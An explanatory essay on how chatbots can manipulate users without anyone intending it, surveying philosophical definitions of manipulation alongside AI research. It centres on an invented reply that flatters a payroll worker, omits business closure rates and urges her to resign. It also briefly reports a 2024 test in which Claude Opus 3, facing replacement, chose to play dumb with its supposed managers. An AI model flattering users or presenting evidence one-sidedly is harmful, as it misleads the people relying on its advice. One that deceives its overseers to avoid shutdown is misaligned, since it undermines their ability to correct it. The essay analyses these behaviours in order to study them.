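# Unwitting Manipulation by Generative AI: When Default Persuasive Habits Depart from Good Influence

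## What is unwitting manipulation by an AI model?

Unwitting manipulation by an AI model is manipulative influence that no user, deployer or developer intended. The subject draws on moral philosophy, where people have debated the definition of manipulation since at least the late 1970s, and on research into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these chatbots ordinary questions about work, money, health and family, and the answers can change what they believe or do even when nobody set out to persuade them.

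In an invented example of unwitting manipulation, a woman with a secure job in a hospital's payroll office asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should quit to start a bookkeeping business. The chatbot first tells her that most people never find the courage even to ask, and describes the choice as one between growth and fear. It mentions rising demand for freelance bookkeepers and surveys in which self-employed people report high satisfaction, but omits how many new firms close within a few years and how long it takes to get the first clients. It confidently recommends that she quit, then offers to draft her resignation letter.

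Every figure in the reply could be accurate, but a careful friend would probably have asked how many months her savings would last and whether she could first take on a client or two at weekends. Nobody involved meant her harm or had a view on whether she should resign.

### Whose intention?

A reply like this involves several parties: the user who typed the question, the deployer that put the model into a product and gave it instructions, and the developer that trained it. The deployer and developer are often the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can also build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Some people would also include the model itself, although most writers on the subject doubt that current systems have intentions in the ordinary sense.

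*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal study of chatbots, lists the options for attributing an intention to an AI system: the intention of its designers, of the product or service, or of the user, or else the system's foreseeable effects. In the job example, we find no intention to manipulate in the designers, the product or the user. That leaves foreseeable effects, but an effect can be foreseeable without anyone having wanted it.

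She wants advice, the deployer wants customers who come back, and the developer wants a model whose answers people like. These aims give both companies a reason to care whether she likes a reply, but no reason to care whether she resigns.

Some related cases involve text that looks much the same. A user who asks a model to write propaganda intends to influence people and uses the model as a tool. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written political propaganda shifted readers by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. The targets of propaganda are third parties, whereas in the job example the person who asks is also the person influenced.

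Now suppose the chatbot belongs to a company that sells business-registration packages and has given the model hidden instructions to steer people towards self-employment. The reply could be the same word for word. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot dialogues, distinguishes a stated intent, such as helping or informing, from a hidden one, such as upselling or keeping the customer. Here the two differ, and the deployer knows it. The case is plausible because, according to Bengio and colleagues, many companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations or use AI sales agents.

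A model can also pursue a plan of its own, at least in the laboratory. In a 2024 test, researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal no matter what, then showed it messages suggesting that it would be shut down and replaced. In its written reasoning, the model decided to be vague and play dumb, and it answered the supposed managers that way. That reasoning records something close to an intent to mislead, although the researchers had told the model to defend the goal. The job example involves no such plan, and no goal that her resignation would serve.

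The wording can be identical in all of these cases, so readers often can't tell them apart from a transcript alone. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) makes a similar point in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation. Telling which it is requires knowing something about how the sentence came about.

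### The vocabulary of influence

Influence is the broadest term and covers any effect one party has on what another believes, feels, wants or does. Persuasion is communication that tends to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, by good means or bad. Rational persuasion does this by giving relevant reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. A reply that compared the woman's likely first-year income with her savings and rent would be an attempt at rational persuasion, whichever conclusion it supported.

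A nudge, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is a deliberate but subtle and non-coercive influence meant to help someone make a better choice. For example, some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, so a surgeon who thinks the operation wise can use the first wording. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to use some wording. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), replies that a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into somebody, but this does not entitle him to shove a rival for the same job out of the door. A chatbot also has to word a choice somehow. Noggle's reply is an objection to people who exploit that fact on purpose, and it leaves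 open what to think when nobody chose the wording.

Deception is the attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. It does not require a lie. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) includes charity appeals that omit how much of the money goes to salaries and overheads. The job example involves nothing close to coercion, which works by force or by threats so strong that nobody could reasonably expect the target to resist.

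The exact definition of manipulation is disputed, but as a working description, it is a morally suspect form of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens with ten tactics that a man named Irving might try on a woman named Tonya after reasons have failed to persuade her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of the option he favours and play down its drawbacks, or put her in a mood that makes that option seem more fitting than it is. He might also make her feel bad about herself and present choosing the other option as proof of the failing. The chatbot's reply somewhat resembles all of these, with its flattery, lopsided figures, excited tone, and hint that staying put would be a kind of cowardice. But Irving wants Tonya to do something, and nobody in the job example has such an aim for the user.

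People often place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion. In one version, the scale measures pressure, with argument exerting none and coercion the most. Manipulation falls in the middle, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward.

Plenty of innocent conduct also falls between rational persuasion and coercion. Noggle's example is dressing up for a date or a job interview. A good suit worn to an interview is very little evidence of what the candidate is usually like, so wearing it hardly counts as rational persuasion. It isn't coercion either, because it threatens nobody, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Trickery is also hard to place on a scale of pressure, because quietly leaving out a fact puts no pressure on anyone. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places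 manipulation among three neighbouring concepts: rational persuasion, deception and coercion. This arrangement has a place for trickery, but knowing which concepts are close to manipulation is still not enough to identify it.

A rule against all influence between argument and threat would forbid a chatbot from giving a friendly greeting, and Klenk warns that the scale can therefore lead to needlessly strict design requirements. Some further feature has to distinguish the flattery in the reply from ordinary good manners. Philosophers disagree about what that feature is, and in particular about whether it has to be something in the influencer's mind.

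### How a model comes to give such a reply

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pre-training, the developer feeds it an enormous number of examples, many of them from the internet, and adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside its network) to improve its predictions. The resulting base model continues any text in a plausible way, which is not yet the same as answering a question. Given the woman's message, it might produce an advice column, a quarrel on a forum or a page from an entrepreneur's memoir.

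Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions, and then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming and supply the reward, but it cannot check whether this woman should resign, so the reward for such questions has to depend on somebody's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers or say which of several they prefer, and a reward model usually learns to predict their verdicts. The raters judge how an answer reads, without finding out how the business went.

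Before the conversation begins, the deployer can add a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally does not see. It may give the chatbot a name, a tone of voice and a list of subjects to avoid, and it is also where a hidden sales goal would usually go. A model's default behaviour is what it does when neither the system prompt nor the user asks for persuasion. The job example concerns default behaviour because the woman asked an open question and the deployer had asked only for a helpful assistant.

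### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of unwitting manipulation by generative AI gets its name from Klenk's 2024 paper, a research agenda for people who design such systems. Klenk argued that manipulation can occur without an intention to trick, and described two kinds of cases that would be missed if such an intention were required.

In one sort of case, a person manipulates others unwittingly by using automated tools. For example, a website owner may run A/B tests, in which software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and adopts the one that performs best. That version may contain a "dark pattern", a design that works against the visitor, such as a subscription that is tiresome to cancel, even though the owner only wanted sales and never chose that design. In the other sort of case, Klenk argues, manipulation emerges from the AI system's own automated behaviour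 without anybody having intended it. Klenk adds that this threat may be much greater than the threat from people who use AI to manipulate on purpose, though this is a conjecture in a conceptual paper.

Unwitting manipulation still involves aiming at an effect, which distinguishes it from accidental influence. A very tall stranger may intimidate people without manipulating them, because he isn't trying to affect them. The website owner did aim to affect visitors, and only the means were unintended. For Klenk, no one needs to have the aim in mind. An automated system can have a goal in the sense that it has a function, as a recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. Manipulation can also serve a good aim. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that a system built to encourage healthier behaviour or better learning may still do so by manipulative means.

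The job example is harder than the website. Nobody tested which reply makes the most people resign, so if the reply has an aim, it came from training. Klenk wrote in 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards any goal beyond predicting text, and treated tuning for effective influence as a possible future use. This understates post-training, because developers were already adjusting their models towards answers that people prefer. The phrase therefore fits ordinary chatbots better than the paper suggested, though not perfectly. A model trained to win approval has not been trained to get anyone to quit a job, and it is unclear whether seeking approval can amount to manipulating someone into quitting.

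This case raises several separate disagreements. One is over what a good adviser owes the woman and whether the reply falls short of it. Someone can think that it falls badly short and still deny that it manipulates her. Noggle held in 1996 that a sincere adviser does not manipulate, however mistaken the advice, so whether manipulation requires intent has to be argued separately. Researchers can measure how often models write this way. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audited five models for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations that did not call for persuasion. Possible causes include training on human approval, the commercial value of users who return, and the trust that people give to fluent text. The consequences depend partly on whether such replies change what people do. If the woman sends the letter and the business fails, there is also the question of who is responsible for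 the advice and what the developer should have done differently.

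## What makes influence legitimate?

The woman in the payroll office got a worse answer than a careful friend would have given her, and we can say what was wrong with it before deciding whether it manipulated her. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends roughly this approach in *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation*. When people call an online influence manipulative, she suggests finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that form of influence is a problem, rather than getting stuck on whether the case meets a particular definition of manipulation.

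Philosophers have not agreed on a list of what good influence requires, but most of their demands fit under six norms:

- Offer reasons that are true and relevant. People need accurate information that bears on the question if they are to reach their own conclusion.
- Present those reasons in proportion. A minor advantage described at length will look like a major one.
- Show only as much confidence as the evidence supports. Listeners often can't check the evidence, so they go by how sure the adviser sounds.
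- Be open about aims. A customer who knows that the adviser earns a commission can discount the advice.
- Leave room for deliberation. The person has to live with the decision, and usually knows things about her own life that the adviser doesn't.
- Do not exploit weakness. Flattery works on a vain person, and alarm on an anxious one, whether or not the recommendation is any good.

These are standards for advice, and they don't yet define manipulation. An overconfident person can break the norm about confidence without manipulating anyone.

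The chatbot's reply does badly on most of the list. It gave the satisfaction surveys but left out the closure rates, was confident without knowing how much money she had, and offered to draft the resignation letter before she had time to think. It is less clear whether the reply does badly on openness, because there was no hidden aim to disclose.

All of this can be true even if nothing in the reply is false, as with the charity appeals that omit overheads. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives the example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes while knowing that everyone will.

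A confident reply can mislead someone even when it moves her belief in the right direction, as Tarsney also notes. Suppose the woman starts out thinking that her business has a 20% chance of lasting five years, and that she would put it at 40% after reading everything publicly available. A reply that moves her to 90% is right to make her more optimistic, but her estimate is now 50 points too high, when before it was 20 points too low.

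### Where the norms come from

The ideal of rational persuasion includes truth, relevance and evidence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written mostly by Google researchers, reports the usual moral defence of such persuasion, that it treats people as agents by appealing to their capacity for reason. The paper adds that the reasons have to suit the listener. An argument in a language she doesn't speak, or in jargon she can't follow, does not count as rational persuasion, and the paper would class it as closer to manipulation in disguise.

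Openness about aims owes more to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who contrasted strategic action with communicative action. An introduction from Tufts University explains that in strategic action, a person makes someone else his instrument by trying to get them to do what he wants, for instance through threats or payment. Communicative action aims at mutual understanding, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes its rationality as directed at that understanding and not simply at success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the contrast to an early distinction between "work", which involves choosing efficient means to an end, and "interaction".

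Habermas's ideal for public debate, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, is that "no force except that of the better argument" should count. Someone who wants agreement on the merits can say what he is after without hurting his chances, while a strategic speaker often can't. This contrast also explains why good reasons are sometimes not enough. A salesman who gives a customer only sound arguments can still be acting strategically, if he would have switched to bad ones had those sold more.

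Wording is a poor guide to which kind of action is taking place. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), three older models wrote replies meant to change the opinions of people on an internet forum. Nearly all of the replies expressed trust, using phrases such as the one in the paper's title, but such expressions were among the rarest features of the human comments that had changed people's minds. The models wrote as if they were seeking common ground even though they were told to win the argument.

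The remaining norms fit best with a set of ideals for belief, desire and emotion that Barnhill adopted from Noggle's 1996 paper. Noggle compares the three to levers that a manipulator can move from their proper settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to them only when they bear on the matter at hand. Desires should follow the person's own judgement about what she has most reason to do. Emotions should rest on true beliefs and make facts stand out as much as they matter.

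In one of Noggle's examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because he hopes the anxiety will make her easier to bully. The layoffs may be real and Jill may be right to worry about them, but they have nothing to do with whose family to visit.

In the draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill tests these ideals on pairs of similar cases. In one case, a father makes his daughter feel guilty about a trip to Brazil by saying that her parents will be sick with fear, when he is really bothered by the expense. In the other, he makes her feel guilty about embezzling from her employer, and she returns the money. Guilt drives both decisions, but the father thinks she deserves to feel guilty only about the embezzlement, so Barnhill counts only the talk about the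 trip as manipulation. In another pair, the smell of fresh cookies is a good reason to walk into a bakery but a poor reason to make an offer on a house.

The chatbot told the woman that most people never find the courage even to ask. Barnhill gives a very similar, explicitly fictional case in which Dick Cheney tells an insecure George W. Bush that he is the kind of man who makes the tough decisions other people aren't brave enough to make. Bush then approves the policies Cheney wants in order to live up to that description. In a variant, an adviser tells Bush that looking tough will help him win re-election. Barnhill does not count this as manipulation, although it encourages more self-interest than a president should have.

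To separate the two, Barnhill adds the condition that manipulation must make people fall short of the ideals in ways that typically go against their self-interest, or are likely to in the circumstances. Influence can therefore breach an ideal without being manipulation. The draft also required the influencer to act intentionally, but the definition Barnhill published in 2014, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, omits the word "intentionally".

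### Why "appeals to reason only" is too strict

A single rule that a chatbot should appeal only to reason would condemn a lot of influence that seems fine, though it would be simpler than all of this. Graphic pictures of what happens to people who smoke or text while driving may tell viewers nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulative, as Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how an action would feel from the receiving end, and if all such influence were manipulation, much of ordinary moral conversation would be too.

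In the 1996 paper, Noggle describes someone who talks vividly about starving children so that the listener feels sad enough to give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" because the speaker means to move the listener towards what the speaker regards as the ideal. The same technique would be manipulation if the speaker meant to move the listener away from that ideal.

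There is also some evidence that people do worse when they try to ignore their feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research by Li and Hsee, who found that advice to "be rational" may steer people away from the choices that would serve them best, since many take it to mean setting their emotions aside. An adviser could properly ask the payroll worker to picture a month in which no client has paid and the rent is due, because the fear this produces is about something that could well happen to her. But describing the whole decision as a choice between growth and fear makes her doubts look like a character flaw, when some are probably good reasons to wait.

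If we try to rescue the rule by counting apt emotions as part of reason, we have to say which emotions are apt. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is close to the question that the appeal to reason was supposed to answer. Noggle concedes that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. This makes the ideals impossible to apply mechanically, but the problem mostly affects borderline cases. Even without a theory of anxiety, we can see that Jack should not have mentioned the layoffs.

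Trusted testimony is a difficult case for the norm about deliberation. People take a pharmacist's word on whether two medicines are safe to take together, and most would gain nothing by trying to work it out themselves. Tarsney raises a similar objection to definitions of manipulation based on bypassing deliberation, since an AI system might be so trustworthy that people simply believe it or act on its advice, and this need not be wrong.

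Leaving room for deliberation plausibly means that the listener must be able to ask why, get an honest answer, and disagree. She doesn't have to deliberate every time. The source must also be reliable on the question. Pharmacists are reliable about drug interactions, but a chatbot that has asked nothing about a user's savings is not comparably reliable about whether she should quit her job.

Barnhill (2016), in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, allows that some responses properly involve no deliberation, and observes that one can manipulate people by feeding such a response "bad inputs". Trust seems to be such a response, and the appearance of expertise without actual expertise would be a bad input.

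Encouragement is easiest to defend when the person has already made up their mind. A man with depression may believe he ought to see a doctor but be unable to bring himself to ring the surgery. More arguments won't help him, because he already accepts the conclusion. In Noggle's terms, his desires have fallen behind his own judgement, and warm encouragement that gets him to call brings them closer to it. Noggle similarly calls it therapy when a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient believes there is reason to do. The payroll worker, by contrast, had no settled view for the encouragement to support, and was asking the chatbot what to think.

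Encouragement is harder to reconcile with the norm about confidence. Teachers tell students they are confident the students can master the material, and Tarsney notes that people tolerate this even when the teacher has no such confidence. A chatbot could avoid some of the difficulty by encouraging the next step without predicting the result, for example by urging the man to make the call without saying how well treatment will go.

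### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the woman resigns and her business flourishes. Her success wouldn't by itself show that the reply was fine, or even that complaining about it would be pedantic.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, any damage that follows from persuasion, from process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy or to the soundness of her decision-making. On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm, even when it leads to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Or it might persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child, when the person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. El-Sayed and colleagues also hold that manipulation does process harm even when the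 outcome is good.

They recommend that developers give more attention to process, partly for practical reasons. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes have many causes, so they are hard to trace back to a conversation, and companies' policies already concentrate on outcomes such as self-harm. A bad process also makes a bad outcome more likely, because it leaves people less able to choose well. This seems right for a system that talks to strangers. The chatbot could not have known how the bookkeeping business would do, but it could have asked about her savings.

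Manipulation can be wrong to some extent even when it helps the person being manipulated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle imagines that Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and that Irving manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably say that he did the right thing on balance, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to help her, which suggests that something still counted against what he did. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong to some extent, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Barnhill's draft gives a more everyday example, in which a nurse flirts with a stubborn heart patient to get him to take his medicine. Barnhill classes the flirting as manipulation even though the medicine is good for him. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler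 and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that online manipulation damages people's economic interests, but that its challenge to their autonomy is deeper.

Not everyone accepts this. Sunstein, as summarized in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, argues that from the standpoint of people's welfare, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and genuinely interested in the other person's welfare. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because small non-rational influences, such as calming a nervous guest, help people get along.

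Much of what Cohen has in mind would satisfy the six norms anyway, since soothing a nervous guest rarely exploits a weakness or misstates a fact. Sunstein's exception is a more serious challenge, but it applies only when the influencer knows the person's situation. The chatbot did not know hers, so even someone who accepts Sunstein's argument has little reason to excuse the reply.

Tarsney also judges influence by its effects. Influence passes the test if it moves people towards choices they would endorse after seeing the relevant public information and having enough time to think, whether or not they end up better off. A thriving business would not make the reply pass this test either, because she might have judged that resigning was a bad bet if she had seen the closure rates.

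### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people do?

People often deceive each other mildly without being punished. A lawyer tells the jury she is confident it will find her client innocent, a politician predicts victory, and advertisers show their products in the best light. Tarsney thinks this is manageable for two reasons. People expect it and use their intuitive understanding of human psychology to adjust for it. They are also roughly equal in intelligence and verbal skill, which limits what anyone can achieve with subtle tricks. Taking someone's life savings, for example, is much easier with outright lies than with carefully selected truths.

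Tarsney argues that AI weakens both of these protections. A model can hold personalised conversations with millions of people at once, and may become able to persuade them very effectively without breaking ordinary standards of honesty. Rival advertisers or parties might not cancel out each other's influence, because one could get a better system a few months before the others. People may also come to depend on these systems. Tarsney admits to following navigation apps so blindly that one could easily route the car past particular billboards or restaurants, and expects people to rely on AI assistants in the same way for a very wide range of tasks.

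Strict standards may also be easier to enforce on machines. Tarsney borrows this argument from Evans and colleagues, who point out that AI systems might be able to meet higher standards consistently, that a machine's freedom to lie matters less than a person's, and that monitoring machines could cost much less. Nobody can test a friend's honesty systematically, but a developer can ask a model the payroll worker's question a thousand times and read the answers.

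Much of Tarsney's case is about advertisers and campaigns that would use AI to mislead on purpose. Scale and reliance clearly matter for a chatbot's default behaviour too, though the point about rivals has little to do with it. A friend who tends to favour bold career moves will influence only a handful of people, while a model with the same tendency influences everyone who asks it for career advice, and none of them can see that the others got the same push. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) lists personalisation, opacity and a lack of user control among the factors that can make online manipulation more effective or harder to contest. At least the first two are common in conversations with chatbots.

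One worry is that stricter standards could become paternalistic. Tarsney considers a model designed to make people believe whatever the evidence supports. It might hide the side effects of vaccines to protect the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to make people more active. Distinguishing this from harmful manipulation would require controversial judgements about what is rational and good, and in practice developers or regulators would make them. This is why Tarsney measures influence against the person's own informed judgement.

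That does not remove the worry completely. Tarsney proposes attaching extra context to what AI systems write, and calls this "minimal paternalism", since in a free exchange of ideas listeners can normally choose which arguments to avoid. Suppose the woman had written that she was definitely leaving and only wanted help with the letter. A chatbot that insisted on going through the closure rates first would be tiresome, and arguably disrespectful. One sentence asking whether she has savings to live on seems about right, and a second reminder would probably be too much.

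A further objection is that strict standards would make chatbots less useful. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people want a service to persuade them, for example in weight management, educational coaching or learning a skill. Someone who has signed up for a running programme and asks for a push doesn't want a balanced summary of the evidence on running. The six norms allow the push because the runner knows what the service is trying to do and chose it for that reason. But signing up doesn't make every method acceptable. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who mixes sound evidence about health with body shaming, which a client who wants coaching may not have agreed to.

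Adapting advice to the person is mostly unobjectionable for similar reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself. If someone has a history of burnout, they think giving that person reasons to take a break is part of rational persuasion. But the same kind of personal knowledge would also help a system frighten an anxious user.

A stricter standard for AI would depart furthest from ordinary manners in its treatment of warmth. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so building rapport always carries some risk of deception. Taken strictly, this would count against much conversation that nobody minds between people. But a chatbot can say "please" and "thank you" without implying that it has an inner life, which it does imply when it tells a user it knows just how she feels. A developer could reasonably keep the courtesy and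 train the model not to claim such feelings.

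## Can something manipulate without meaning to?

A reply can break most of the norms of good influence and still not count as manipulation, because manipulation may also require a certain state of mind in the influencer. Everyday usage is inconsistent about this. When we accuse a colleague of manipulating us, we usually mean that he had a hidden aim. But people also complain that apps manipulate them, often without a particular culprit in mind.

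Recent AI research hasn't settled the matter either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding of the influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, often covertly. The chatbot's reply to the payroll worker doesn't meet the first definition, which requires deliberate action, but it might meet one of the others, depending on what counts as a goal.

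### The case for requiring intent

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation has a mental element, as most crimes do. Lawyers call this element *mens rea*, and it separates murder from a fatal accident. According to the summary of Baron's view in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. They need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it. On this view, a father who wants his son to visit more often, and says whatever seems to work, would be manipulating him even if he sincerely denied it.

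Kate Manne, another philosopher, replies that the motive itself can be unconscious. In Manne's example, a woman named Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan has no conscious plan to do this, but an unconscious wish to make them feel guilty may still best explain why the presents are so lavish. If Manne is right, asking Joan what she meant won't settle whether she is manipulating her relatives, and we have to ask what explains her behaviour. But Joan has a mind in which a motive could go unnoticed, and it is much less clear that a chatbot does.

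*Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) defines manipulation as intentionally influencing someone in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgement. In one case, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers wrongly believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which contain the same drug. A pill has to have some colour, and no colour is true or false, so Cohen concludes that the company manipulated its customers without deceiving them. If the company had made the pills blue only because its factory had no other dye, buyers would make the same mistake, but on Cohen's definition nobody would have manipulated them.

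Noggle has revised the account built on ideals for belief, desire and emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 2025 version, called the Mistake Account, holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The manipulator tries to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, or to make an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own judgement about what is best. The account includes akratic choices to cover pressure, which the older version handled badly. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a phone has no false beliefs about phones, but may have acted against their better judgement. It isn't obvious that all pressure works this way, because a parent might sensibly decide that peace at home is worth the price of a phone.

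Requiring intent explains why "you manipulated me" is an accusation, and why someone whose manipulation fails has still done something wrong. It also keeps accidents from counting as manipulation. But on all of these views, the reply in the job example is not manipulation unless the model itself can have the required intent.

Carroll and colleagues propose a thin sense of intent, in which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about minds or excusing designers. Work by Kenton and colleagues suggests one possible sign of intent. They treat a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour were its actions to affect the world differently. We could ask, then, whether a chatbot would stop flattering people if flattery stopped working. A model with fixed weights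 would probably continue for quite a while, but another round of training might remove the habit. If so, the training process responds to the effects of flattery, and the model's behaviour is only a result of that process.

### Definitions based on the influence itself

If intentions are this hard to find, we could instead define manipulation by features of the influence. The most popular proposal is that manipulation is hidden. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explain hidden influence as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This captures a real complaint, because people can't consent to an influence they haven't noticed, and they can't resist it much either.

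Plenty of manipulation happens in full view, though. An estate agent bakes cookies before a viewing, and the buyers know why. A company makes a subscription so tedious to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what it is doing to them. Klenk uses both cases against the hidden-influence view, and nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure pose the same problem for it. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden, but a nagging teenager's intentions are obvious.

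The view also counts too much as manipulation. Many ordinary decisions arise from mental processes that people don't notice, and most of the influences that trigger those processes are harmless. For AI systems, it matters a great deal what has to stay hidden. Klenk lists three possibilities, which are the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and how the message came about. If hiding how the message came about were enough, all unlabeled AI-written text would be manipulative. Klenk also worries that if exposing an influence means it is no longer manipulation, the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to be more alert, when it would be fairer to restrain whoever is influencing them.

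The payroll worker can see the flattery on her screen but not that the closure rates are missing, although a single follow-up question might reveal them. The reply's influence is therefore partly hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's full definition of manipulation also requires someone to target her vulnerabilities intentionally, which nobody did here.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Sunstein has defended a version of it, and the philosopher Allen Wood describes manipulation as circumventing or subverting a person's rational decision-making. Taken literally, bypassing reason suggests hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. None of the ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya would then count as manipulation, because she keeps deliberating through all of them. On a looser reading, an influence bypasses reason if it skips conscious deliberation.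 But that would include ordinary trust in what other people tell us, and sensible rules of thumb such as picking the option one recognises when recognition is a good guide.

Perhaps the most awkward case for this view comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because she has worked out that arguments are the most effective way to win. She doesn't care whether the arguments are sound. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) thinks she is still manipulating the voters, even though her arguments engage their reason.

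One repair is to define manipulation as damaging someone's reasoning instead of bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, the manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This seems closer to the truth and fits flattery well. But philosophers use "reasons" in many senses, including what is objectively good for a person and what seems good to her, so anyone using this definition has to specify which reasons manipulation interferes with. Renzo's version also brings back the requirement of intention.

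Since each criterion misses something, some researchers combine them. Kenton and colleagues (2021), as Tarsney quotes them, define manipulation by an AI system as communication that provokes a response which benefits the system. The response must also have one of three causes: the system bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure, facing a penalty from the system for not doing as it says. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too wide, since it could cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

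A definition that lists alternatives joined by "or" has the false positives of every item on the list. It also doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common, and Klenk points out that the remedies could differ, because a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but not against pressure. Requiring a benefit is a separate problem, because it isn't clear what benefits a chatbot. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking at the training objective. By that standard, the payroll worker's approval benefits the model and her resignation does not, so whether the case counts as manipulation depends on which of the two we call the response.

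Lists remain common in testing, where they give people something to look for. *CogManip* (2026) sorts 15 strategies into three groups according to whether they distort information, exploit emotions or advance covert goals. The taxonomy in *The Hidden Puppet Master* includes hidden intent, exploited vulnerabilities and personalisation, but an act can count as manipulation without having every feature.

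Cohen defends this looser approach on philosophical grounds in a 2025 book. Cohen now thinks that manipulation can't be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, and that we call an influence manipulative when it makes sense to picture it as operating a person like a mechanism. Relevant features include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects and an intention to influence in this mechanical way. No single feature is essential, so an influence can be more or less manipulative. The chatbot's reply has several of these features but lacks the intention, so it falls somewhere in the middle. That may well be accurate, but it won't help a developer decide whether to train the habit out.

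### The indifference account

On Klenk's indifference account, influence is manipulative if it aims at a particular goal and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. Wanting to affect people is fine, and so is being good at it. Influence becomes manipulative when someone picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person what reasons she has to believe or do something.

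A fraudster might use generative AI to write a text message that seems to come from a child in distress. If manipulation is a kind of trickery, he is a manipulator because he wants the parent to believe something false. Klenk observes that few fraudsters deceive for the sake of deceiving. This one wants money, and he would presumably send an honest message if that made more money. The same explanation applies to Gorin's politician, who would drop her sound arguments as soon as they stopped winning votes. Klenk used to call this attitude "carelessness", but gave up the word because it suggests laziness, and manipulators often take great care over what works.

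So far the account describes an attitude, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a view about the manipulator's mindset. Klenk also reads it in terms of function, so a recommender system can meet it without having a mind. Suppose YouTube's "watch next" feature offers someone an extremist video. It selects the video because such videos hold people's attention, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch. The feature therefore functions manipulatively, whatever its designers intended.

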